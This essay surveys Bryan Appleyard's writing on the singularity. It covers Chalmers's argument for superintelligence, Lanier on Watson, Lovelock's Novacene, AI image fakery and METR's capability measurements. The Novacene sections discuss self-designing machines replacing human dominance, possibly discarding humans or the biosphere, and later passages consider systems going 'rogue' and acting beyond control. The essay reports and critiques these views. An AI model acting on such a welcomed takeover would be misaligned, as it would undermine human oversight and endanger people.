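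The comparison describes Kurzweil's hopes fairly and is plainly true of Terasem. It explains less well why anyone thinks a singularity will happen. Believers in the Rapture expect God to cause it whatever engineers do, and no experiment would make it more or less likely. Kurzweil expects people to build the machine in stages and has published dated predictions about those stages, which is why Luu could mark so many of the predictions wrong. Someone can also expect superintelligence without expecting salvation. The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, argued only that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

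In 1992 Appleyard mourned what Europeans lost when they gave up a shared faith, and in the Spectator he calls religion "a human constant", so he does not use the word simply as an insult. He objects to faith in the singularity because its adherents present it as science, and because, unlike followers of most traditional religions, they look forward to the end of humanity. The first objection depends on whether the scientific case for the singularity is any good.

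### Computer chips and intelligence

Appleyard writes that believers in the singularity rely on exponential growth in technology, and that the only model for this is the growth in the power of computer chips over recent decades. That growth may not continue, and even if it does, he sees "no reason to think it will lead to real machine intelligence". He quotes Andrew Blake, then head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, as saying that there is "no scientific basis for any of this".

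The philosopher David Chalmers had already dealt with much of this in an academic article, *The Singularity* (2010), which distinguishes two ideas that Appleyard conflates. One is a "speed explosion", in which computers get faster at an increasing rate. Suppose that designers take two years to double the speed of a computer, and that machines then take over the designing. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, speed would become infinite within four years if nothing stopped the process. The laws of physics would stop it, but perhaps not until machines were far faster than brains.

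In an "intelligence explosion", an idea from I. J. Good, each generation of machines designs a more capable one. This could happen even if chips never got faster, as long as the machines kept finding better programs. Chalmers says an intelligence explosion is logically independent of a "speed explosion", in which machines keep getting faster, so Appleyard's doubts about chips count only against the speed explosion.

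Chalmers agrees with Appleyard that forecasts based on hardware are weak. He wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017) defends the extrapolation, arguing that computing power had grown exponentially for more than a century, through several entirely different kinds of hardware, and that no forecast is more conservative than one that extends a long trend. This supports a prediction about computing power. A prediction about intelligence needs a further step, and Appleyard was right to ask for it. But he was wrong that there was no reason to expect more computing power to help produce intelligence, because faster computers let researchers try methods that were previously too slow to be worth running.

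### Google, TED and floating cities

Appleyard argues in the New Statesman that such bad forecasts are popular because of "money and faith". He calls the future a "land-grab". Eric Schmidt of Google had co-written *The New Digital Age*, which describes a world where most people have compulsory digital identities and those who refuse become suspects. Appleyard observes that this vision assumes companies like Google will get unlimited access to information. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had suggested setting aside "some small part of the world" for experiments free of regulation, and Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, was backing the Seasteading Institute, which planned floating cities in international waters. In Appleyard's view, these men were presenting their own wishes as inevitable.

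He makes a similar complaint about TED, the series of short lectures. Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego, told a TED audience about an astrophysicist who had made a good pitch to a possible donor. The donor turned him down for not being inspiring enough and advised him to be more like the popular writer Malcolm Gladwell. If donors choose research this way, forecasts affect which research gets done. Kurzweil's forecasts brought in money. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Singularity University, which he helped found, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course and $25,000 for a ten-week one.

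Appleyard suggests that futurologists "enforce rather than merely predict the future". This is the most original part of the 2014 essays, but it fits poorly with the part about failed forecasts. He adds that enforcing the future cannot work, but sometimes it can. A company that predicts the end of privacy, and then builds the services that end it, may well turn out to be right. If superintelligence is possible, the billions that rich believers spend on it make it more likely to arrive, so their wealth is some reason to expect their plans to succeed as well as a reason to worry about them.

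### Lanier on Watson

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Appleyard writes that IBM advertised it as a breakthrough for AI, but that Lanier had observed it was "nothing more than" a new phrase-based search engine.

Lanier's remark was milder and came earlier, in August 2010, six months before the contest. He wrote that if IBM had instead announced a "phrase-based search engine" that improved on Google, the engineers would have earned just as much deserved recognition and the public would have learned more about what the technology was for. He was suggesting how to describe the technology, and the words "nothing more than" are Appleyard's.

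Lanier was more critical after Watson won. In MIT Technology Review's *It's Not a Game* (2011), he explained that much of the work was teaching software to find statistical correlations in huge collections of text, and argued that this is different from understanding meaning. He also described a test in which the physicist Stephen Wolfram typed *Jeopardy!* clues into ordinary search engines and found that the first result often contained the answer. Lanier granted that finding such a page is easier than giving the answer. A reader's comment on Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011) quotes David Ferrucci, who led the project at IBM, as saying that winning the game was "far from" conquering the understanding of language.

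Lanier worried most about what such publicity does to people's idea of themselves. He wrote that people were coming to see one another "as computers, just as we think of computers as people". He gave the example of the writer Clay Shirky, who had suggested that real thought takes place in a kind of global brain when people pass on one another's messages on Twitter. Lanier also feared that talk of intelligent machines would let people avoid responsibility for decisions they had handed to software.

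Appleyard had made a similar point in 2011 about people simplifying themselves to suit machines. In the Spectator he goes further, saying that we can "make the Singularity more likely by stupefying ourselves". This confuses a singularity with the belief that one has occurred. If people become easier to impress, they may accept a mediocre machine as their equal, but the machine will be no better at designing its successor. Lanier's warning is about how people judge machines and treat each other, and would apply whether or not a superintelligence arrived.

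### The preface of 2016

*The Singularity* (2016), a collection edited by Uziel Awret, grew out of two special issues of the Journal of Consciousness Studies. It reprints Chalmers's article, followed by twenty-six responses and his reply. Appleyard wrote the preface, which the philosopher Stephen Cave called "brilliant" in the Literary Review.

According to *AI vs IQ* (Cave), Appleyard argues that a singularity would change everything so completely that "there is nothing merely human that is worth saying" about what would follow. Cave compares this with the chapter by the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who thinks people probably lack the concepts to understand such an alien being. Appleyard still wants readers to engage with the idea of a singularity, because it is central to how people now imagine the future and because they are already letting their machines overtake them.

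In July 2014 Appleyard had called the singularity "absurd" and a "ridiculous faith". The 2016 preface, as Cave describes it, treats it as something that might or might not happen. The reason for Appleyard's interest had changed much less. Towards the end of the New Statesman essay he had already written that what matters about futurology is what it reveals about the present, and had quoted Samuel Johnson on man's habit of seeking "all his consolations in futurity".

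The claim that nothing human would be worth saying is too strong. If nobody can guess what a superintelligence would do, people have an excellent reason to discuss whether to build one before they do. People would also design at least the first machine in the series. It would also be odd if a singularity made it pointless to say that pain is bad.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers sets out the case for superintelligence in three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one is false:

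1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters", and they include disasters like nuclear war, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

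Chalmers supports the first premise partly with an argument about copying the brain. Every organ seems to be a machine, in that its parts obey laws. If the brain is one too, engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly what a person does, which would be human-level AI. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

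Most of Appleyard's points concern the first premise, but few of them count against it. His remark that "we are nowhere near creating a thinking machine" could be true even if one arrives in two hundred years. The failures of Simon and Minsky count against forecasts of twenty or thirty years, but Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Appleyard's doubt that faster chips would produce "real" intelligence is a weak objection to someone who does not rely on chips and is concerned only with behaviour.

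He comes closer when he writes about neuroscience. In the New Statesman he ridicules the expectation that researchers will soon map and copy the brain and so expose "the mechanistic foundations of the mind". The argument from copying the brain fails if the mind has no such foundations, but Appleyard does not argue that it has none. He attacks neuroscientists who say free will and the self are illusions, and someone could agree with him about both and still think the brain is a physical system that engineers might copy.

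Appleyard does not specifically address the second and third premises, although the third may be the easiest to doubt, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If every generation of machines were 10 per cent more capable than the one before, the fiftieth would be about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gains were 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, capability would level off about 21 per cent above where it started. Good's reasoning shows that improvement can continue, but not how large the steps will be. According to Fourmilab, some contributors to Awret's book argue that more computing power need not bring more ability to design.

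If people heeded Appleyard's warnings and refused to build such machines, their refusal would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, because it would prevent a singularity without showing that the argument was wrong.

### Does it matter what forecasters want?

Cave had once been a sceptic for much the same reason as Appleyard. The "quasi-religious awe" around the singularity put him off, and as a student of mythology he recognised its promises of immortality and limitless power. He came to think that this was not an argument against the singularity, because people can project ancient fantasies onto an event that then takes place. For example, people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it.

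Cave is right as a matter of logic, because a belief can be true whatever led people to hold it. The Spectator essay sometimes reads as though calling the singularity a faith were enough to refute it. But most Spectator readers could not check a forecast about AI themselves and had to decide how far to trust the forecaster, whose motives and record are relevant to that decision.

Suppose a reader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a singularity this century hears an expert predict one. If the expert would predict it nine times in ten when it was true and one time in ten when it was false, the reader should raise the chance to 50 per cent. If the expert wants the event so much that he would predict it nine times in ten either way, his prediction carries no information, and the reader should stay at 10 per cent. Kurzweil kept promising rapid gains in life expectancy after the first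 deadline had passed, which suggests that he is closer to the second kind of expert, at least about death.

A reader who stops trusting Kurzweil should therefore return to their earlier view of the singularity, which may not have been that it is absurd. Appleyard is open to the same doubt, because he had been defending human uniqueness against scientists since 1992 and would probably have dismissed the singularity whether or not it was coming. Chalmers's argument is less open to this doubt because a reader can examine its premises without trusting him.

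## Lovelock's Novacene and Appleyard's writing on AI since 2017

By the end of 2016 Appleyard had begun to ask why people want intelligent machines at all. In *The descent of man*, published in The Spectator on 10 December 2016 ahead of a robot exhibition at London's Science Museum, he wrote that building robots looks suicidal, because they will take people's jobs and may eventually replace humans. He added that people no longer agree on anything, such as a soul, that makes humans special, so they have little ground for resisting. In 1992 he had blamed science for that loss of agreement.

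His answer is that robots are seductive. A machine with a human face arouses pity, anger or lust, but knowing that it is a machine cancels the feeling, and people find this both attractive and repellent. In the television series *Westworld*, visitors to a theme park can sleep with robots or shoot them without any obligation to them. But the curator, Ben Russell, told him that people in Japan do not share the Western fear of robots, so the unease may owe more to Western films than to the machines. Appleyard's own example of driverless cars suggests that people build such machines because they are useful. He finds the arguments for the cars "potent" (fewer accidents, less congestion, freedom for the old and disabled) and those against them "threadbare". People may still lose something in the process, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation no longer keep a mental map.

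Appleyard also argued in the article that intelligence needs a body. Early researchers, he said, had concentrated on abstractions, when the hard problems were getting a machine to stand up or to recognise a chair from any angle. The roboticist Steve Grand had spent years teaching his robot Lucy to tell an apple from a banana. Appleyard called it "absurd" to credit software with intelligence and thought robotic cars and weapons might conceivably become intelligent first. His view was already out of date. Nine months earlier a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and ordinary software could sort photographs of apples from photographs of bananas. But Appleyard no longer ruled out an intelligence explosion, which he noted some people expected soon after 2030.

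### Lovelock's argument

*Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019), credited to "James Lovelock with Bryan Appleyard", presents such an event as welcome. Lovelock (1919–2022) was a British chemist and inventor who had worked outside universities since the 1960s. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life.

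*Novacene* depends on the Gaia hypothesis. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, gives Lovelock's figures: the sun's output has risen by 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, enough to have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilised it, yet the planet has stayed habitable. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson built a computer model, Daisyworld, to show how this could happen without anyone intending it. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well on a cool planet and warm it. As the sun brightens, white daisies, which reflect heat, spread and cool the planet. Biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould dismissed Gaia as a metaphor, and Watson later doubted that every living planet must regulate its climate. But few scientists now dispute that life strongly affects the climate.

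Lovelock then argues that once AI systems can design and copy themselves, they will evolve by natural selection into a new form of life. He calls these beings cyborgs, though they have no flesh. According to the publisher's summary of Lovelock and Appleyard's *Novacene*, the cyborgs will think 10,000 times faster than people and will see us as we see plants. They will also need a cool planet, as we do. Since living things help keep the Earth cool, the cyborgs will have a selfish reason to preserve life, including human life.

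Lovelock's cyborgs would think 10,000 times faster than people, so one could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Appleyard makes a more extravagant claim in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, a profile he wrote when Lovelock was 101. He says such beings could digest all human thought since the first settlements, 12,000 years ago, "in minutes". At Lovelock's speed, one cyborg would need more than fourteen months to get through 12,000 years of thought, even if only one person had been thinking at a time. To do it in ten minutes, it would have to think about 630 million times faster than a person.

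### Would the cyborgs keep people?

The argument is weakest where it moves from cyborgs needing a cool planet to cyborgs needing people. Most of life's cooling effect on the Earth comes from plants, plankton and microbes, while people are currently warming it. The London Review's reviewer wondered whether nostalgia or a sense of humour would lead the cyborgs to keep humans. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* quotes Lovelock's suggestion that cyborgs may "exhibit collections of live humans", as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

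The cyborgs may not need plants either. UnHerd's reviewer, who had written a book about the dangers of AI, asked what would stop beings so powerful from stripping away the warm atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into processors. Lovelock expected cyborgs to cool the planet by engineering as well as by conserving life, but the more they can do by engineering, such as shading the Earth with mirrors, the less reason they have to keep forests or anything else alive. They might not even need the Earth. Appleyard says in the profile that people have nowhere else to go, but that is because people need air, water and food, and a machine that runs on sunlight needs none of these.

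The sun is also a poor reason for haste. An increase of 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years comes to less than a millionth of one per cent in a century, which is roughly how long Lovelock expected the Novacene to last. The ageing sun would affect the cyborgs' plans only if they cared about the very distant future. Lovelock's partial answer was that a cooler planet would better withstand a sudden shock such as a huge volcanic eruption. Carbon dioxide is a more pressing problem, since it warms the Earth within decades. Computers need somewhere to shed their heat, but chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so machines may not need the planet to be as cool as people do.

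Natural selection, which Lovelock told Appleyard was "the driving force" of the whole process, causes a further difficulty. In Daisyworld a white daisy that reflects sunlight cools both itself and the planet, so selection favours a trait that also regulates the climate. But a cyborg that used more power than its rivals might out-compete them while heating the planet for everyone. Lovelock needed a reason to think that cyborgs would be more like the daisies than like coal-burning humans.

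UnHerd's reviewer objected most strongly to Lovelock's belief that all this is inevitable. If the outcome depends on how people build the machines, treating it as fixed discourages them from taking care. He also complained that the book has no references, citing its remark that bumblebees have played football. Lovelock was right about the bumblebees, but a web search persuaded the reviewer that they were honeybees, a mistake that a reference could have prevented.

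### Appleyard's part in the book

Library catalogues list both men as authors, but Appleyard describes his part as editing. In the profile he says that Lovelock wrote a 55,000-word text so strange that it baffled the publisher, who passed it to Appleyard. His first thought was "Is he deranged?", followed quickly by "Ah, I see!" In three months he "shortened, clarified and organized" it and added some poetry. Appleyard (2022), in *A tribute to my friend James Lovelock*, says only that he helped to finish it. Krzanowski, in a review also called *Novacene*, suggests that the book's ideas develop those of Lovelock's earlier *A Rough Ride to the Future*, published in 2014, the year Appleyard was calling the singularity absurd.

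The book's optimism is therefore Lovelock's and may not be Appleyard's. In his summary, Appleyard describes the survival of human consciousness as Lovelock's "great hope". He calls Lovelock's ideas crazy "in a good way" and compares them to great art, which is high praise from him but not a claim that they are true. According to the tribute, Lovelock himself grew gloomier to the end, appalled by the failure to cut carbon emissions and afraid that population growth would lead to mass starvation.

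Even so, the collaboration is surprising, because *Novacene* contains most of what Appleyard had mocked in Kurzweil. Lovelock relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that "Moore has been proved right", although the London Review's reviewer noted that the growth was slowing. He expects human dominance to end soon and welcomes it. He also uses the language of salvation, saying that people have "redeemed" themselves for the harm they did to the Earth by becoming "parents and midwives to the cyborgs". But he leaves out personal immortality, the part of Kurzweil's faith that Appleyard had attacked at greatest length.

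Friendship may explain much of this, since Appleyard had known Lovelock for thirty years. Lovelock also gave humans back an important place in the universe, if only until their successors arrive, and Appleyard had missed that since his first attack on scientism. Lovelock believed that humans are probably the only beings who understand the universe, and that through them it has become aware of itself. Yet in the profile Appleyard also praises Gaia for removing humanity from its "pedestal", although he had once complained that Galileo did much the same. He seems to mind the demotion less when it makes people part of a larger living whole.

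### Photographs and servants

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a daily subject for newspapers. Appleyard's Spectator articles after that concentrate on photographs. In *No one should trust the camera in the age of AI*, Appleyard (2023) wrote about pictures from the war between Israel and Hamas. The writer Sean Thomas was using Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions, when he found a prompt for a colour photo of a child in the rubble of a house in Palestine. The resulting image was almost entirely convincing. Tim Marshall, a veteran war correspondent, told Appleyard that this might be among the last conflicts whose images people could confidently believe.

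Appleyard points out that photographers faked pictures long before AI. During the American Civil War they moved corpses to improve a composition, and most historians now think that Robert Capa staged his famous picture of a falling Spanish soldier. Appleyard is wrong, however, that Joe Rosenthal posed the marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima. Rosenthal photographed a second, larger flag as it went up, and the story that he staged it began because he took a posed group picture afterwards.

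Appleyard thinks software that detects fakes will not settle such arguments, because each side will produce its own. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, Israel and its critics both offered technical evidence and nobody changed their mind. He therefore suggests that people might as well treat news photographs like paintings, as possible truths. He says that war thrives on certainty and that "If no photo can be trusted, no photo can be exploited". This is too hopeful, because universal doubt would not stop propagandists from using images to stir up people who already agree with them, and it would let anyone guilty of an atrocity dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

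Appleyard nearly made this mistake himself. In The Spectator's *That Trump photo is magnificently real* (2024), he discusses Evan Vucci's picture of Donald Trump, bleeding and with his fist raised, moments after a gunman shot at him. Internet users called it staged within hours, and Appleyard admits he would also have said "AI" if he had not already watched the live coverage. He believed the picture because television showed the same event and because it circulated too quickly for much doctoring. Readers can apply these ordinary tests without software that recognises fakes, and doing so is better than treating every photograph as a painting.

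Appleyard's *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas in the summer of 2024, reviews *The Atomic Human* by Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Lawrence uses "atomic" in its original sense of "uncuttable". He asks whether, as machines take over one human ability after another, anything will be left that they cannot take, and he looks for it in human limitations. Two computers can share everything they hold almost at once, but two people have only talk and observation, and even old friends know little of each other's thoughts. In Appleyard's summary, the long effort to communicate despite this made human minds so complex.

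Lawrence gives the name "System Zero" to programs that use people's data to guess what they want, such as those that recommend films. These programs narrow what people see while making them feel known, which develops the worry about "machine readable" people in Appleyard's 2011 book. Lawrence ends by urging people to keep machines as their servants. Appleyard replies, "of course we must, but will we?" He doubts it because there is no limit to human folly, and he warns that "the machine god would be no friend of ours". This view is Appleyard's own and is nearly the opposite of Lovelock's forecast.

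His main evidence is Facebook, which grew so fast that it lost track of how outsiders were using it. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the personal information of 87 million users. Appleyard says the machine had "gone rogue", but people took that data, and others failed to protect it. The case does support his doubt about whether companies will keep control of their systems when control slows their growth. He is less convincing when he calls computers babies that would be helpless outside their special rooms, because a program running on a computer in such a room can still act anywhere a network reaches.

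Appleyard seems to have written little about AI since then. The Spectator's list of his articles includes later pieces on nuclear power, English Christianity, spiders and the history of kissing, but none with a title about AI. His April 2026 review for Engelsberg Ideas was about the decline of London. The list does not cover The Sunday Times, where he may have said more. He does not appear to have publicly revised what he wrote in 2014.

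### The claims of 2014, twelve years later

In 2014, Appleyard made two claims that readers can now test. He said that "we are nowhere near creating a thinking machine" and that believers in the singularity had only one model of exponential growth, the power of computer chips.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that the best model's horizon was about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months. Horizons have lengthened a good deal since then. Most of the tasks involve software, and models still fail half the tasks at their horizon length. Even so, few people would deny that a programmer has to think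 to complete an hour-long task of this kind.

Mathematics provides an example that does not depend on METR's choice of tasks. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and have helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems. The Olympiad's organisers set new problems every year and ask for proofs, so contestants cannot look up the answers.

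In 2014 Appleyard approved of describing IBM's Watson as a search engine, but a search engine cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. The medals also count against his 2016 claim that intelligence needs a body, since the programs that won them have none. He could answer that the programs gained experience of the world indirectly, by learning from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but then a machine can get the benefits of a body from text without having one.

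The claim about chips was doubtful even when he made it, because the cost of reading a human genome had fallen more than a thousandfold in the previous seven years, much faster than the cost of computing. It is now plainly wrong about AI. METR's time horizons, which measure what the machines can do rather than how fast they run, have also grown exponentially. Faster chips are part of the cause, but companies also bought many more of them, and researchers found better ways to train the models.

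None of this amounts to a singularity, but Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, thinks one may be near. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he expects people to look back on the present in ten years and realise they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". This is only a forecast, and Hassabis has as strong an interest in it as Kurzweil ever had in his. But "absurd", Appleyard's word for the idea in 2014, no longer fits now that AI systems can write complex code, which is part of the work of building their successors.

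### Ability, understanding and consciousness

Appleyard could still defend his first claim by saying that these machines do not really think. The Yale Review distinguishes the growing skill of AI systems, which have also helped to design drugs and forecast the weather, from the story that "true artificial intelligence has finally arrived". The distinction is reasonable, but it matters what these systems are supposed to lack.

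If it is understanding, we can test for it. Teachers find out whether a student understands a subject by setting a problem the student cannot have memorised, and the Olympiad is a test of that kind, though only in one subject. A person who can solve such problems can usually also tell when a simple question makes no sense. The same may not be true of a machine, which may understand some things well and others hardly at all.

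If the missing ingredient is consciousness, an Olympiad medal does not answer Appleyard's doubts of 1992, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its author felt anything while writing it. Those doubts are also a more serious problem for *Novacene* than anything in its treatment of climate. Lovelock could accept the end of human dominance because the cyborgs would go on understanding the universe in our place. UnHerd's reviewer answered by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a world of brilliant but unconscious machines as "a Disneyland with no children". Such machines might keep the Earth cool and solve every problem in physics, but the self-awareness that Lovelock most wanted to save would have ended with us.
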